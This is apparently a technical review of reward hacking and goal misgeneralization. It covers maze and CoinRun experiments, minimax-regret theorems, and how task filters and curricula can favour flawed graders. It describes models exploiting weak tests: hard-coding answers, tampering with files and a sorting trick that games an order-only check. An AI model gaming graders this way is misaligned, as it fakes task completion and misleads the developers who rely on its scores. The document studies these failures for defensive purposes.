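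This seems to conflict with the GRPO arithmetic, since in more than a tenth of the groups with any passing program, only false positives earned reward. A possible explanation is that the flaws had so little in common. A missing test case lets a particular wrong program pass on one problem, but the same program earns nothing on others. On the problem with the largest persistent flaw, the 55 wrong programs that Zhang confirmed were all different. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, one word earned reward on every problem.

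If so, the two experiments support the idea that shared flaws are more dangerous than idiosyncratic ones. But they differ in other ways that could explain the results, such as the type of task. Zhang's models were also small, and a more capable model might find a general strategy where Zhang's made only scattered mistakes. A better test would keep the model, the problems and the number of false positives the same, and vary only whether the false positives came from one trigger or many.

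Zhang's result also concerns ability more than goals. A model that aimed only to pass tests could score just as well on the new problems, because passing about 100 thorough tests usually requires a correct program. To detect a change in the model's goal, the new problems would have to include graders that it could pass without writing a correct program.

### Telling a habit from a goal

A model that starts every answer with "Certainly!" has learned a habit, and nothing about that behavior suggests that it represents the grader at all. An agent with the proxy goal of passing the grader would adapt what it does to the grader it faces. The two can look identical in training, so telling them apart requires distinguishing environments such as these:

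| New environment | An agent with a narrow habit | An agent whose goal is to pass the grader |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can see that the old trick no longer works | keeps using the trick | stops using it |
| The old trick fails but a different exploit is available | does not look for the new exploit | finds it and uses it |
| Only honest work will pass | tries the old trick and fails | does the honest work, if it can |
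| Honest work and an easier exploit would both pass | uses the exploit only if it resembles the old trick | uses the exploit |

The last row helps to rule out a third possibility, that the agent has learned to take shortcuts only when it is stuck. Such an agent would also pick up new exploits, but it would solve the easy tasks without shortcuts. All of these tests need a comparison agent trained on the same tasks with sound graders, because some models hard-code answers even without training on flawed graders.

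The experiments so far cover only parts of this table. Egashira and colleagues' models kept using their trigger on steps with a correct grader, but they could not detect which grader was in use, so an agent of either kind might have done the same. Khalifa and colleagues' models switched from tampering with files to hard-coding answers, which we would not expect from a narrow habit alone. This switch does not show whether they would have cheated on problems they could easily solve.

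In one attempt to prevent cheating, Khalifa and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use the loophole during training. When they removed this instruction afterward, the cheating almost disappeared, although the loophole was still there. This suggests that learned exploits can depend heavily on context, since an agent that had come to value passing the test for its own sake would have had the same reason to cheat without the instruction.

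## The argument that variety removes proxy goals

In most of the training experiments so far, every task had the same flaw, so exploiting it always paid. A varied suite might be safer. An agent that learned a proxy goal in one kind of environment would eventually encounter another kind in which the proxy earned nothing, and training would correct it. The argument has four premises:

1. A proxy goal survives training only where pursuing it earns the same reward as pursuing the intended goal.
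2. A more varied suite includes environments in which the two goals require different behavior.
3. In those environments, the grader rewards the intended goal and not the proxy.
4. Training then moves the agent towards the intended goal.

Most of the evidence comes from small agents in simple games, where researchers could make sure that the grader was correct.

### The coin at the end of the level

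In the video game CoinRun, a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. A program generates the levels, so they all differ. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) changed the training levels so that the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Only the coin earned reward. When they later put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skillfully, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

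The reward was correct throughout training, but "get the coin" and "go to the end" required the same moves in every level. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes the general result that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralization. The result does not determine which goal the agent will learn, but another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments suggests that this depends on what is easier for the agent to learn. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then let it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in training had favored color over shape.

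Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of CoinRun agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. Randomizing its position in just 2% of levels made the agents much less likely to miss the coin, and doing so in more levels helped further. This result is the classic evidence for the argument from variety, but it also shows that the kind of variety matters. The generator could already produce as many levels with different layouts as the researchers wanted, but the agent did not learn to pursue the coin from these, because the coin was always at the end of the level.

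It can also be hard to tell which proxy an agent has learned. Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going every time, so its goal was closer to "move right" than to "go to the wall". Yet the part of the network that predicts future reward gave its highest value to the position just before the wall. The ordinary training levels could not have revealed this difference.

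### How a proxy can survive in a few distinguishing levels

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out how often the two goals must come apart in training. They call each generated maze a *level*, and a level here corresponds to one environment. Let V(π; θ) be the return that policy π can expect in level θ, meaning its total reward with later rewards counting slightly less. For a given intended goal and proxy goal, they define two kinds of level:

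- A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal.
- A level is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return for the intended goal.

Only distinguishing levels can discourage optimal pursuit of the proxy during training, and whether they do depends on how the agent pursues it. Suppose a mouse is meant to find cheese in a maze, but its proxy goal is to reach the top-left corner. If the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse that stays in the corner earns no reward, while one that visits the corner and then fetches the cheese loses only a little.

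Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share after deployment. Ordinary training rarely reaches the exact maximum of its objective, the average return over the training levels. Let ε be the optimizer's tolerance, meaning how far below that maximum training may stop.

Theorem 1 assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1. If α ≤ ε, then some policy has an average training return within ε of the best, but after deployment it pursues the proxy goal optimally and falls more than βC short of the best return for the intended goal.

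To prove this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues construct a policy that pursues the proxy in every level. It loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance. After deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels. For example, if ε = 0.02, α = 0.01, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, the policy's training average is at most 0.01 below the best, so training could stop there. After deployment, its average is more than 0.45 below the best.

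The first premise is therefore too strong. A proxy goal can persist even if it sometimes earns less reward than the intended goal, as long as the average difference is small. The theorem shows only that a policy that pursues such a proxy is near-optimal, not that training will find it.

Training may fail to rule out the proxy even when the proportion of distinguishing levels, α, exceeds the tolerance, ε. If pursuing the proxy leads to a loss of L in each distinguishing level, the average loss is αL, which is within the tolerance as long as αL ≤ ε. With ε at 0.02 and L at 0.1, up to a fifth of the levels could be distinguishing without ruling out the proxy. An agent that completes its tasks but makes needless changes along the way might have such a proxy goal if the grader deducts only a tenth of the marks for those changes.

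An earlier maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues fits this account. They placed the cheese at random within a region around one corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. While the region was small, an agent that headed for the corner would have ended up near the cheese, so the proxy probably reduced its performance only slightly.

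### Minimizing the worst-case regret

Training could instead concentrate on the levels where the agent does much worse than it could. The regret of policy π in level θ is

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where the maximum is over all policies π′. A mouse that always goes to the corner and stays there has almost no regret when the cheese is in the corner and high regret when it is elsewhere. The *minimax expected regret* objective looks for the policy with the smallest regret under the worst possible distribution of levels:

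minimize over π: max G(π; Λ),

where Λ is any distribution over the available levels and G(π; Λ) is the average regret under it. This works like a game in which an adversary chooses the levels that expose the agent's weaknesses.

According to Theorem 2, any policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best possible return under every deployment distribution over those levels. The proof relies on the agent seeing the whole level. The agent could then, in principle, act optimally in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε under any distribution. The share α no longer matters, because the adversary can choose rare levels at any frequency. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within ε of optimal under every distribution is within ε of the minimax optimum.

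The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary could have chosen, and it weakens if the agent cannot observe the full state. If two levels look identical but require opposite actions, no policy can be optimal in both. The bound on the loss then becomes ε + g, where g is the unavoidable worst-case regret minus the unavoidable regret in deployment. Language-model agents usually see only part of their environment's state, so the weaker bound applies to them.

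Choosing levels by regret also works better than choosing them by low reward, because an adversary that looks for low reward can choose impossible levels. An impossible level has no regret, since even the best policy earns nothing there. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues chose levels by low reward, unsolvable mazes made up about 80% of the chosen levels in most runs of one game, compared with about 18% of the generator's ordinary non-distinguishing levels. The agents failed to learn even the ordinary task. The choice of method would matter in a suite like Zhang and colleagues' generated websites, where about half the tasks were impossible before repairs.

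### Three games and three training methods

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three maze games:

| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Most training levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | reach the cheese | reach the top-left corner | cheese in the corner | cheese anywhere |
| Cheese on a Dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | cheese and dish together | cheese and dish apart |
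| Keys and Chests | open chests, each of which uses up a key | collect keys as well as open chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests |

In Keys and Chests, collecting every key makes sense when keys are scarce but wastes time when there are more keys than chests. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also tried 0% and 100%. They then tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

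*Domain randomization*, the standard training method, draws new levels from a fixed mixture, regardless of how the agent is doing. It trains the agent to get a high average return, so Theorem 1 applies.

*Robust prioritized level replay* keeps a store of 4,096 levels. Some of the time, it draws new levels from the generator and estimates the agent's regret on them without training. The rest of the time, it trains the agent on levels from the store and updates their regret estimates. High-regret levels stay in the store and others drop out. The method can repeat a rare level many times, but only after the generator has produced it.

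*ACCEL*, short for "adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels", adds a third step. It makes altered copies of levels it has just used for training, for example by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, and keeps the copies with high regret. In the main experiments, the edits could create distinguishing levels only from other distinguishing levels that ACCEL had already found.

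Replay and ACCEL are both forms of unsupervised environment design, and both need an estimate of regret. The agent's current return is easy to measure, but the best possible return is harder to find. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two estimators:

max-latest: Ĝ(π; θ) = V̂max(θ) − V̂latest(π; θ)

oracle-latest: Ĝ(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V̂latest(π; θ).

V̂latest is the current agent's average return in the level, and V̂max is the highest return of any attempt at the level so far. The oracle instead computes the true maximum. In the cheese games, it finds the shortest path, and in Keys and Chests, it compares 21,600 possible orders for collecting keys and opening chests.

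Suppose the mouse could earn 0.98 in a level by going straight to the cheese, but now goes to the corner and earns nothing. If it once reached the cheese quickly by luck, both estimators give a regret of about 0.98. If it has never reached the cheese, max-latest gives a regret of zero, so the level looks useless for training.

### How many distinguishing levels the agents needed

Domain randomization needed very different shares of distinguishing levels in different games.

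| Game | Share at which domain randomization avoided the proxy |
|---|---|
| CoinRun (Langosco and colleagues) | large improvement at 2%, the smallest nonzero share tested |
| Cheese in the Corner (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | about 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | about 1% |
| Keys and Chests (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | about 10% |

Below these shares, Abdel Sadek and colleagues' agents did well on ordinary levels. In the distinguishing levels, they kept their skills but used them for the wrong goal, going to the corner, going to the dish or carrying more keys than they could use.

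Regret-based selection usually worked with fewer distinguishing levels because it selected them more often than the generator produced them. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods avoided the proxy when 1% of generated levels were distinguishing, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with the oracle performed best, remaining robust in all three games at every nonzero share tested. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried a version of ACCEL that could move the cheese freely or change the number of keys and chests. It avoided the proxy even when the generator produced no distinguishing levels, because it could create its own.

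In Cheese on a Dish, domain randomization gradually overcame the proxy goal at a share of 0.1% when training continued past 200 million steps. At lower shares, it was less robust even after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods were after 200 million.

The thresholds also depend on how noticeable the proxy is. In the main Cheese on a Dish experiments, the agent's input repeated the dish's position six times but gave the cheese's position only once. When it gave each position once, even domain randomization was fairly robust with a small share of distinguishing environments. The 1% and 10% figures are therefore not general rules for how many a suite needs.

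Regret-based selection failed in Keys and Chests when ACCEL used the max-latest estimator, and did worse than domain randomization. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so an agent is unlikely to achieve a high return in one by chance. Its best return so far stays low, so its estimated regret is also low, and ACCEL does not select the levels most needed for training. ACCEL succeeded in the same game with the oracle, so the failure probably came from the estimate.

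Many coding environments include a reference solution that serves as something like an oracle. If it passes the tests, the best possible reward is known to be 1. But the estimated regret is then high on every task the agent cannot yet solve, whether it lacks the skill or is pursuing the wrong goal. Training on high-regret tasks would include both kinds of failure, and in a difficult suite, most of those tasks might provide little evidence about the agent's goal.

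### More environments or a larger distinguishing share

The second premise is that a more varied suite will contain distinguishing environments. Adding environments does not by itself increase the share that are distinguishing. Suppose that 10 of a suite's 1,000 environments are distinguishing. Adding 10,000 more from the same generator would give about 110 distinguishing environments out of 11,000, which is still 1%. If training draws environments at random and the total number of attempts stays the same, the agent attempts distinguishing environments no more often than before. Adding 100 environments designed to separate the two goals to the original suite would instead raise the share to 10%, or 110 out of 1,100.

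The larger suite could still help by making it harder for an agent to memorize the distinguishing environments as exceptions and pursue the proxy everywhere else. The agent would have to memorize 110 of them instead of 10. But the average reward it loses by pursuing the proxy, which Theorem 1 depends on, would not change.

The distinguishing share also differs from proxy to proxy. If half of a suite's tasks take place in shops and half in hospitals, no agent can succeed everywhere by learning a trick that works only with shop orders. But if no task calls for a refusal, as in Agent World Model, the share of environments that distinguish "do what the user legitimately wants" from "always act" is zero, and adding more types of business would not raise it. Variety is therefore most likely to remove proxies that depend on the features the generator varies.

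Distinguishing environments also need to differ from each other. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried distinguishing levels in which the cheese was always within a limited area around the corner, then tested agents with cheese anywhere in the maze. Domain randomization performed poorly for every size of area they tried. The regret-based methods did better in some cases, but maps of the agents' performance in the main experiments showed places where some agents still failed to find the cheese.

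### What more environments do for capability

Studies of language models have varied the number of environments more directly, but they measured how well the models solved problems. In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 to write programs that each generate many puzzles of one type and check the answers. They started from about 100 topics, asked for eight programs on each, and kept 418 after filtering, counting each program as one environment.

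To separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 16,000 puzzles in each run, varying the number of programs the puzzles came from. They then tested it on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 types of reasoning task. Before training, it had scored 65.9%.

| Programs | Puzzles from each | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 40 | 75.19% |
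| 100 | 160 | 69.85% |
| 25 | 640 | 71.20% |

The model did best with 400 programs, but it did slightly worse with 100 than with 25. He and colleagues report one randomly chosen set for each number of programs, and a different choice of 25 or 100 might have changed the order of those two results. They also drew some topics from the benchmark's own categories. A larger sample would have covered more of those categories, which could explain part of the gain.

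Zeng and colleagues found a more consistent pattern with their hand-built environments. They trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments, with each larger set containing all the smaller ones, and tested them on 2,500 problems from 50 environments not used in training. All four models improved as the number of environments grew. Even one environment could have supplied as many problems as training needed, so the benefit came from having more types of problem.

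These experiments are good evidence that variety helps models solve unfamiliar problems. But they did not measure which goal the models had learned, and neither did Zhang's comparison of weak and thorough tests.

Greater capability without the right goal could even be harmful. Langosco and colleagues list a diverse training environment as a prerequisite for goal misgeneralization, because an agent that has only memorized its moves will fail in a new situation without competently pursuing any goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues warn that making skills more robust without fixing the goal could make outcomes worse. If a suite became more varied in every respect except the one that separates the intended goal from the proxy, it could produce an agent that pursues the proxy more skillfully in more situations.

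### Whether training then favors the intended goal

Even when distinguishing environments are common and graded correctly, an agent may keep the proxy goal, because training can reinforce the intended behavior only if the agent sometimes tries it. Zeng and colleagues' training method replaces any problem on which all attempts earn the same reward. If an agent had mastered the ordinary environments, this rule would remove most of them and leave a higher share of distinguishing ones, provided that attempts in those had mixed results. The effect would resemble regret-based selection. But if every attempt in a distinguishing environment pursued the proxy and failed, the rule would remove that environment too. Zeng and colleagues did not test how the rule affects a model's goals.

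What an agent has learned earlier also matters. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach objects with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. Many agents trained in two stages, with a different goal object in each. The researchers then gave each agent pairs of objects and recorded which it reached first. They tested 108 such agents on 276 pairs.

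The agents still valued features from the first stage after the second stage, even when the second goal lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, such as being a cross, the agents came to value that feature more but put less value on the new goal's other feature. Reversing the order of the stages could substantially change what an agent preferred at the end.

This seems to count against the fourth premise, since later training did not erase the earlier values. However, each training maze in these experiments contained only the current goal object. The second stage therefore had no red crosses to chase, and an agent that still liked them was not penalized for it. Brown and Young's findings are better evidence that old values persist when later training doesn't penalize them than that distinguishing environments fail to remove them. They do suggest that the timing of distinguishing environments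 may matter as well as their number. A developer who first trained an agent on flawed environments and later switched to sound ones might not get the same result as with the sound ones alone.

A habit can also survive because it is harmless, like the opening "Certainly!" in Egashira and colleagues' experiment. Training in environments that distinguish a proxy goal from the intended one removes a behavior only if that behavior lowers reward in those environments.

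### From maze agents to language models

The agents in these games were small networks that started with no knowledge and learned from pixels or simple grids. Abdel Sadek and colleagues could train most of theirs in an hour or two on a single graphics processor. A language model, by contrast, has already learned from a vast amount of text, and has usually gone through several later stages of training, before it attempts its first environment.

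The argument from variety could be stronger or weaker for language models than for the mouse. The mouse was never told to look for cheese and had to learn its goal from reward alone. A language model receives instructions that state the goal in words, which may make the intended goal easier to learn and reduce the number of environments needed to distinguish it from proxies. But a language model also has concepts of tests and graders, so "pass the tests" may be an easier goal for it to learn than it would be for a mouse.

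The researchers also knew which proxy to look for, because they designed each game around a pair of goals. They could label a level as distinguishing by checking where the cheese was. Regret-based selection does not need these labels, but measuring the share of distinguishing levels does. A developer with a suite of thousands of generated tasks would first have to guess the possible proxies, then work out which tasks distinguish each one from the intended goal.

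### When the grader rewards the proxy

The third premise is most at risk in a generated suite. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that, in distinguishing levels, the reward for the intended goal is reliable, and they acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such rare cases. The assumption held in their mazes because the program gave reward only for reaching cheese or opening chests. Neither theorem covers a grader that rewards something else.

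Automatically generated graders often make errors. Zeng and colleagues tried to have leading language models write their environments, but found it difficult to make the models' graders robust to the many kinds of answer an agent might give. They ended up writing the environments themselves. Environments that distinguish a proxy goal from the intended goal may be especially difficult to grade because they often involve unusual cases. In Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, model-written programs failed together most often on edge cases.

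In the simplest case, a flawed grader gives the same score whether an agent pursues the intended goal or the proxy. Suppose a suite has 1,000 simulated shops, and in 100 of them the customer wants to cancel one order but keep several others. These 100 should discourage an agent from cancelling everything. If every grader checks only whether the one order was cancelled, cancelling everything also gets full marks, so none of the 100 environments discourages it. If only 5 of the 100 graders had this flaw, the other 95 would still discourage it.

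Graders can also favor the proxy outright. Let α again be the share of distinguishing environments, and let f be the fraction of those in which the grader rewards only the proxy. In the rest, it rewards only the intended goal. If rewards are 0 or 1, the intended goal earns more than the proxy on average by

α(1 − f) − αf = α(1 − 2f).

If α is 10% and a few unrelated mistakes make f equal to 0.1, the intended goal is ahead by 0.08. If a shared flaw raises f to 0.9, the proxy is ahead by 0.08. In that second case, doubling the share of distinguishing environments doubles the proxy's lead to 0.16, so variety strengthens the incentive to pursue the proxy. Regret-based selection would not correct this, because it calculates regret from the same faulty rewards.

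If the proxy goal is to pass the grader, the third premise is false by definition, because the grader cannot give more reward for doing the task than for passing its own checks. More variety in the tasks would not change that.

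## How automatic task selection can favour flawed environments

An agent can train on a different share of flawed environments than the suite contains, because developers often filter the tasks first or let an automatic curriculum choose among them. Most selection rules depend on how often attempts earn reward. A task that the agent can pass only by exploiting the grader's mistakes may have the same pass rate as a hard task that it is just learning to do, and such a rule will treat the two alike.

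### How the rules choose tasks

A common rule is to keep only tasks that a model solves sometimes but not always. Tasks it always or never solves provide no learning signal under GRPO, so removing them saves computing time. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), many developers limit training to problems that the starting model solves 20% to 80% of the time. *ProgAgent* (2026), which generates tool-use tasks, keeps those with pass rates above zero and below 80%. This removed 35 of its 250 candidates.

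The model that filters the tasks can differ from the one being trained. *Endless Terminals* (2026) has OpenAI's o3 attempt each generated command-line task 16 times and keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds.

Other selection rules apply during training. Zeng and colleagues' curriculum drops an environment's easiest levels as it raises the difficulty, so the model trains on a moving range of difficulty.

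A curriculum can also rank tasks by *learnability*, which is p(1 − p) for a task with pass rate p. This is zero if the model always or never succeeds and highest, at 0.25, if it succeeds half the time. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) draws four times as many questions as it needs, has the model attempt each one eight times, and trains on the most learnable. On competition mathematics problems, this raised one model's final accuracy from 22.8% to 24.9%. It also matched the ordinary method's best result in less than a third of the training steps.

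*Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (2025) instead scores whole categories of problems by their average absolute advantage. For standard GRPO with rewards of 0 or 1, this average is 2√(p(1 − p)), where p is the pass rate, so it also peaks at p = 50%.

Regret-based curricula usually have to estimate regret, and *No Regrets* (2024) describes two common methods. One uses the highest return so far, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues' max-latest estimator does. The other measures how much better attempts go than the agent predicted. Most of this research uses games and simulated robots, but *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (2024) applies the minimax-regret principle to prompts for language models.

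Some curricula target an agent's particular weaknesses. *DeliveryGym* (2026) tests a simulated delivery agent for traffic violations, failure to reroute around obstacles and poor coordination of orders, then adjusts the training tasks to address the weaknesses it finds. After 100 updates, the agent earned 18% more than one trained on a uniform mixture of tasks. In *From Trainee to Trainer* (2026), the model in training reads summaries of its own failures and changes the settings of the program that generates its next environments.

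### Filtering an invented suite

Suppose a suite has 1,000 tasks, 600 solvable and 400 impossible. Twenty of the impossible tasks have an exploit, so tasks that reward only an exploit make up 2% of the suite. A filter keeps every task that a model passes at least once. If the model solves all 600 solvable tasks and finds all 20 exploits, 620 tasks remain, and the share that reward only an exploit rises to 20/620, or 3.2%.

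Now suppose the developer keeps only the hard tasks, which include 150 of the solvable ones. The 20 impossible tasks also count as hard because their exploits are difficult to find. The exploit-only share is then 20/170, or 11.8%.

These figures follow from the assumptions, not from an experiment. The second step matters more than the first. The first removes 380 tasks that gave GRPO no training signal because they never earned reward, and there are still 30 solvable tasks for every exploit-only task. The second removes 450 tasks that rewarded honest work, which leaves only 7.5 solvable tasks for every exploit-only task.

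The result also depends on how well the filtering model finds exploits. If each exploit works in 5% of attempts, 16 attempts per task would uncover about 11 of the 20, and the final share would be about 7%. A stronger model would retain more of the hard, solvable tasks but might also find more exploits, as Rajan's stronger attacker did. *Endless Terminals* treats a task as solvable if o3 succeeds at it, but a success confirms this only if the tests reject o3's wrong solutions.

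Filtering tasks by pass rate can remove some flawed ones. An upper limit of 80% excludes a task that the model already exploits in nearly every attempt, because the task looks too easy. A lower limit of 20% excludes a task whose exploit works 5% of the time. But if the developer repeats the filter during training, the second task can return once the agent has learned the same exploit on other tasks and its pass rate on this one has risen above 20%.

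Wrong answer keys pose a similar problem. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) distinguishes "active" wrong labels, which the model sometimes produces as its answer, from "inactive" ones, which it never produces. Training can reinforce a wrong label only if it is active. A filter that requires at least one success therefore removes tasks with inactive wrong labels and keeps those with active ones.

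This makes the surviving errors harder to correct. Gupta and Joshi report that methods to compensate for grader noise work when the error rate is constant among wrong answers and constant among right ones, but fail when it depends on the question.

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) uses a more elaborate filter, partly to remove mislabeled samples and unstable rewards. A weak model and a strong model each attempt every problem 16 times, and the filter compares their pass rates. This should help with errors that affect both models equally. But if the strong model often finds an exploit and the weak one rarely does, the flawed task's pass rates look like those of a good hard problem.

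### When regret includes the reward for an exploit

Suppose a curriculum estimates regret as the best return so far minus the recent average. If an agent has exploited an impossible task once in 20 attempts, its best return is 1 and its average is 0.05, so the estimated regret is 0.95. A solvable task with a 60% success rate scores 0.40, and a task the agent has never passed scores 0. The table compares this estimate with the other two measures. All the scores are calculated from the definitions.

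| Task | Pass rate | Learnability | Average size of advantage | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible, with a rarely found exploit | 5% | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| Solvable but hard | 5% | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| Solvable and often solved | 60% | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Impossible, with a learned exploit | 90% | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Never passed | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A curriculum that always chose the task with the highest regret would keep giving the agent the exploitable task until the exploit worked more than 60% of the time. The task's score would then fall below 0.40, and the curriculum would switch to another task. By then, the agent would have practised the exploit a lot and could use it in other environments that shared the flaw.

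The hard but solvable task has the same scores, so the curriculum favors rare successes whether or not they are exploits. The danger depends on how many of those successes are exploits.

A more accurate estimate of regret would not solve the problem. Under the flawed grader, the best possible return on the impossible task is 1. An estimator that accounted for this would assign high regret to all 20 exploitable tasks, including those with exploits the agent had not yet discovered.

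Some exploits could also cause the curriculum to keep selecting the same task indefinitely. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) discusses "regret stagnation", in which randomness or hidden information keeps regret above some minimum however well the agent learns. If an exploit depended on a random timing error that occurred in 5% of attempts, the agent could not learn to trigger it more often. The best return would remain 1 and the average would stay near 0.05, so the task's score would stay near 0.95.

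Learnability, by contrast, gives the rarely exploited task low priority at first, then high priority when the exploit starts to work about half the time. A learnability curriculum is therefore less likely to help an agent discover a rare exploit, but it could speed up the spread of one the agent has already begun to learn.

### Raising the difficulty beyond honest work

A task can become harder without its exploit becoming harder. For example, the grader for a list-sorting task might check only that the answer is in ascending order. The agent could then answer 1, 2, 3 and so on, up to the length of the list, whatever numbers the list contains. Lengthening the list makes it harder to sort but barely affects this exploit.

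In a curriculum like that of Zeng and colleagues, an agent that used this trick consistently would keep reaching the 90% accuracy needed for the next level. The lists would get longer, and the short ones it could sort without the trick would drop out of its training. Eventually the trick might be the only behavior that earned reward. Zeng and colleagues' own grader would catch the trick because it compares the answer with the output of a sorting program. Their method also discards problems on which every attempt earns the same reward, so once the trick always worked, training would neither reinforce nor discourage it.

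The closest experimental evidence comes from Deng and colleagues, who found that exploits took over earlier when problems were ordered from easy to hard. They suggest that this order concentrates hard problems late in training, and that correct solutions to these problems are rare and so compete only weakly with exploits. This would also explain why filtering for hard tasks could be risky. But the experiment compared different orders of the same problems and did not test a curriculum that responds to the agent's performance.

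Deng and colleagues also used their simulator to choose four orders predicted to delay the takeover. In real training runs, the takeover came 96.6% later on average than with four comparison orders, and the models solved slightly more problems honestly before it happened. The size of the improvement is hard to interpret because one of the comparison orders put the most exploitable problems first. The result is still good evidence that developers can reduce exploits by changing which tasks an agent sees and when, without removing the loopholes.

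### How selection could help

Selection can also give an agent more practice on the rare tasks that expose a proxy goal, as it usually did in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' correctly graded mazes. Suppose that 30 of the 150 hard, solvable tasks in the invented suite are distinguishing environments with sound graders. Selecting the hard tasks raises the share of distinguishing environments from 3% to 17.6% and the exploit-only share from 2% to 11.8%. Both shares grow by the same factor, so the selection rule favours the flawed environments as strongly as the ones that could correct the proxy goal.

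The tasks that a curriculum favors are also good candidates for an audit. On average, a random sample of 50 tasks would include one exploit-only task if drawn from the original suite and about six if drawn from the 170 selected tasks. Developers could also look for tasks that spread exploits to other tasks. Deng and colleagues used their simulator to rank problems by how much they spread exploits. A typical exploit for the highest-ranked problem returned fixed answers for three grid sizes and zero for everything else.

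Such hard-coded programs were at first much rarer than ordinary wrong programs that passed the visible tests, but they came to dominate training. An audit of only the most common false positives would therefore have missed the important ones. However, the simulator is less useful for unknown flaws because it requires training runs in which someone has already identified the exploits.

A more direct defense is to check each task against a reference solution. For its command-line tasks, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) required a script containing the reference solution to earn full reward in all five runs, and a script that did nothing to earn zero in all five. If the reference solutions were genuine, this check would remove all 400 impossible tasks from the invented suite, including the 20 with exploits. The exploit-only share would fall to zero, and the 30 distinguishing environments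 would make up 20% of the hard tasks.

When an agent writes the reference solution, that solution could be an exploit. In *CLI-Universe* (2026), an agent attempts each task with a hint, and the tests must fail before its solution is applied and pass afterward. An impossible task would survive this check if the agent passed by exploiting the tests. The pipeline also requires an attempt without the hint to fail. This probably removes many tasks with an obvious exploit, but it would usually miss an exploit that worked in 5% of attempts. *ProgAgent* adds a separate agent that writes its own solver and checks whether the tools, data and grader match the instructions.

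Solvable tasks with weak graders are harder to remove, because a correct reference solution passes them too. They may also be very common. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026), an evaluation agent read the instructions, grader and files of each task in three suites of command-line environments. It judged that a model could pass the grader without solving the task in 40.4% of TMax, 51.4% of TermiGen and 67.2% of TerminalTraj-5k. These judgments come from reading the tasks, not from confirmed exploits, so the true rates could be lower.

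Favouring the harder of these tasks is still a problem after the reference check, because it selects those on which honest work rarely succeeds and a given exploit has the greatest advantage.

### Asking a model which tasks are interesting

A task can have a suitable pass rate and still not be worth training on. For example, an agent could learn to kick a ball into a goal from thousands of slightly different positions. *OMNI* (2023) therefore uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting as well as learnable. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) extends this to a system that also writes the environments.

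OMNI-EPIC keeps an archive of tasks that agents have learned or failed to learn. A language model reads a few similar tasks from the archive, proposes a new one, and writes code for the simulated world and the reward. The system then compares the proposal with its nearest neighbors in the archive and discards it if it seems uninteresting. Otherwise, a simulated robot trains on the task, starting from what an earlier robot learned on a similar one. If the robot fails, the language model revises the environment, for instance by changing the reward or simplifying the world, and the robot tries again. In one run, the robots learned 16 tasks and failed at 6.

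The interestingness check does not depend on the pass rate, so it would not favour a task merely because the robot had found a rare exploit. But a novel task can have a faulty grader, and the rest of the process still depends on success. OMNI-EPIC uses a separate function, also written by a language model, to decide whether a robot has succeeded. Faldor and colleagues argue that this function is less vulnerable to reward hacking because the robot does not train on it.

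That separation helps, but the function still determines which tasks enter the archive as successes. If a revision made the function too lenient, the robot would be more likely to pass and the revisions would stop. The flawed task could then serve as a model for new tasks, and the robot's behavior as a starting point for learning them. This is an inference from the design, since Faldor and colleagues measured the variety of tasks and the robots' progress, but not how often flaws spread. In a study with 50 participants, the function agreed with human judgments of success 72.7% of the time, but this figure doesn't distinguish lenient mistakes from strict ones.

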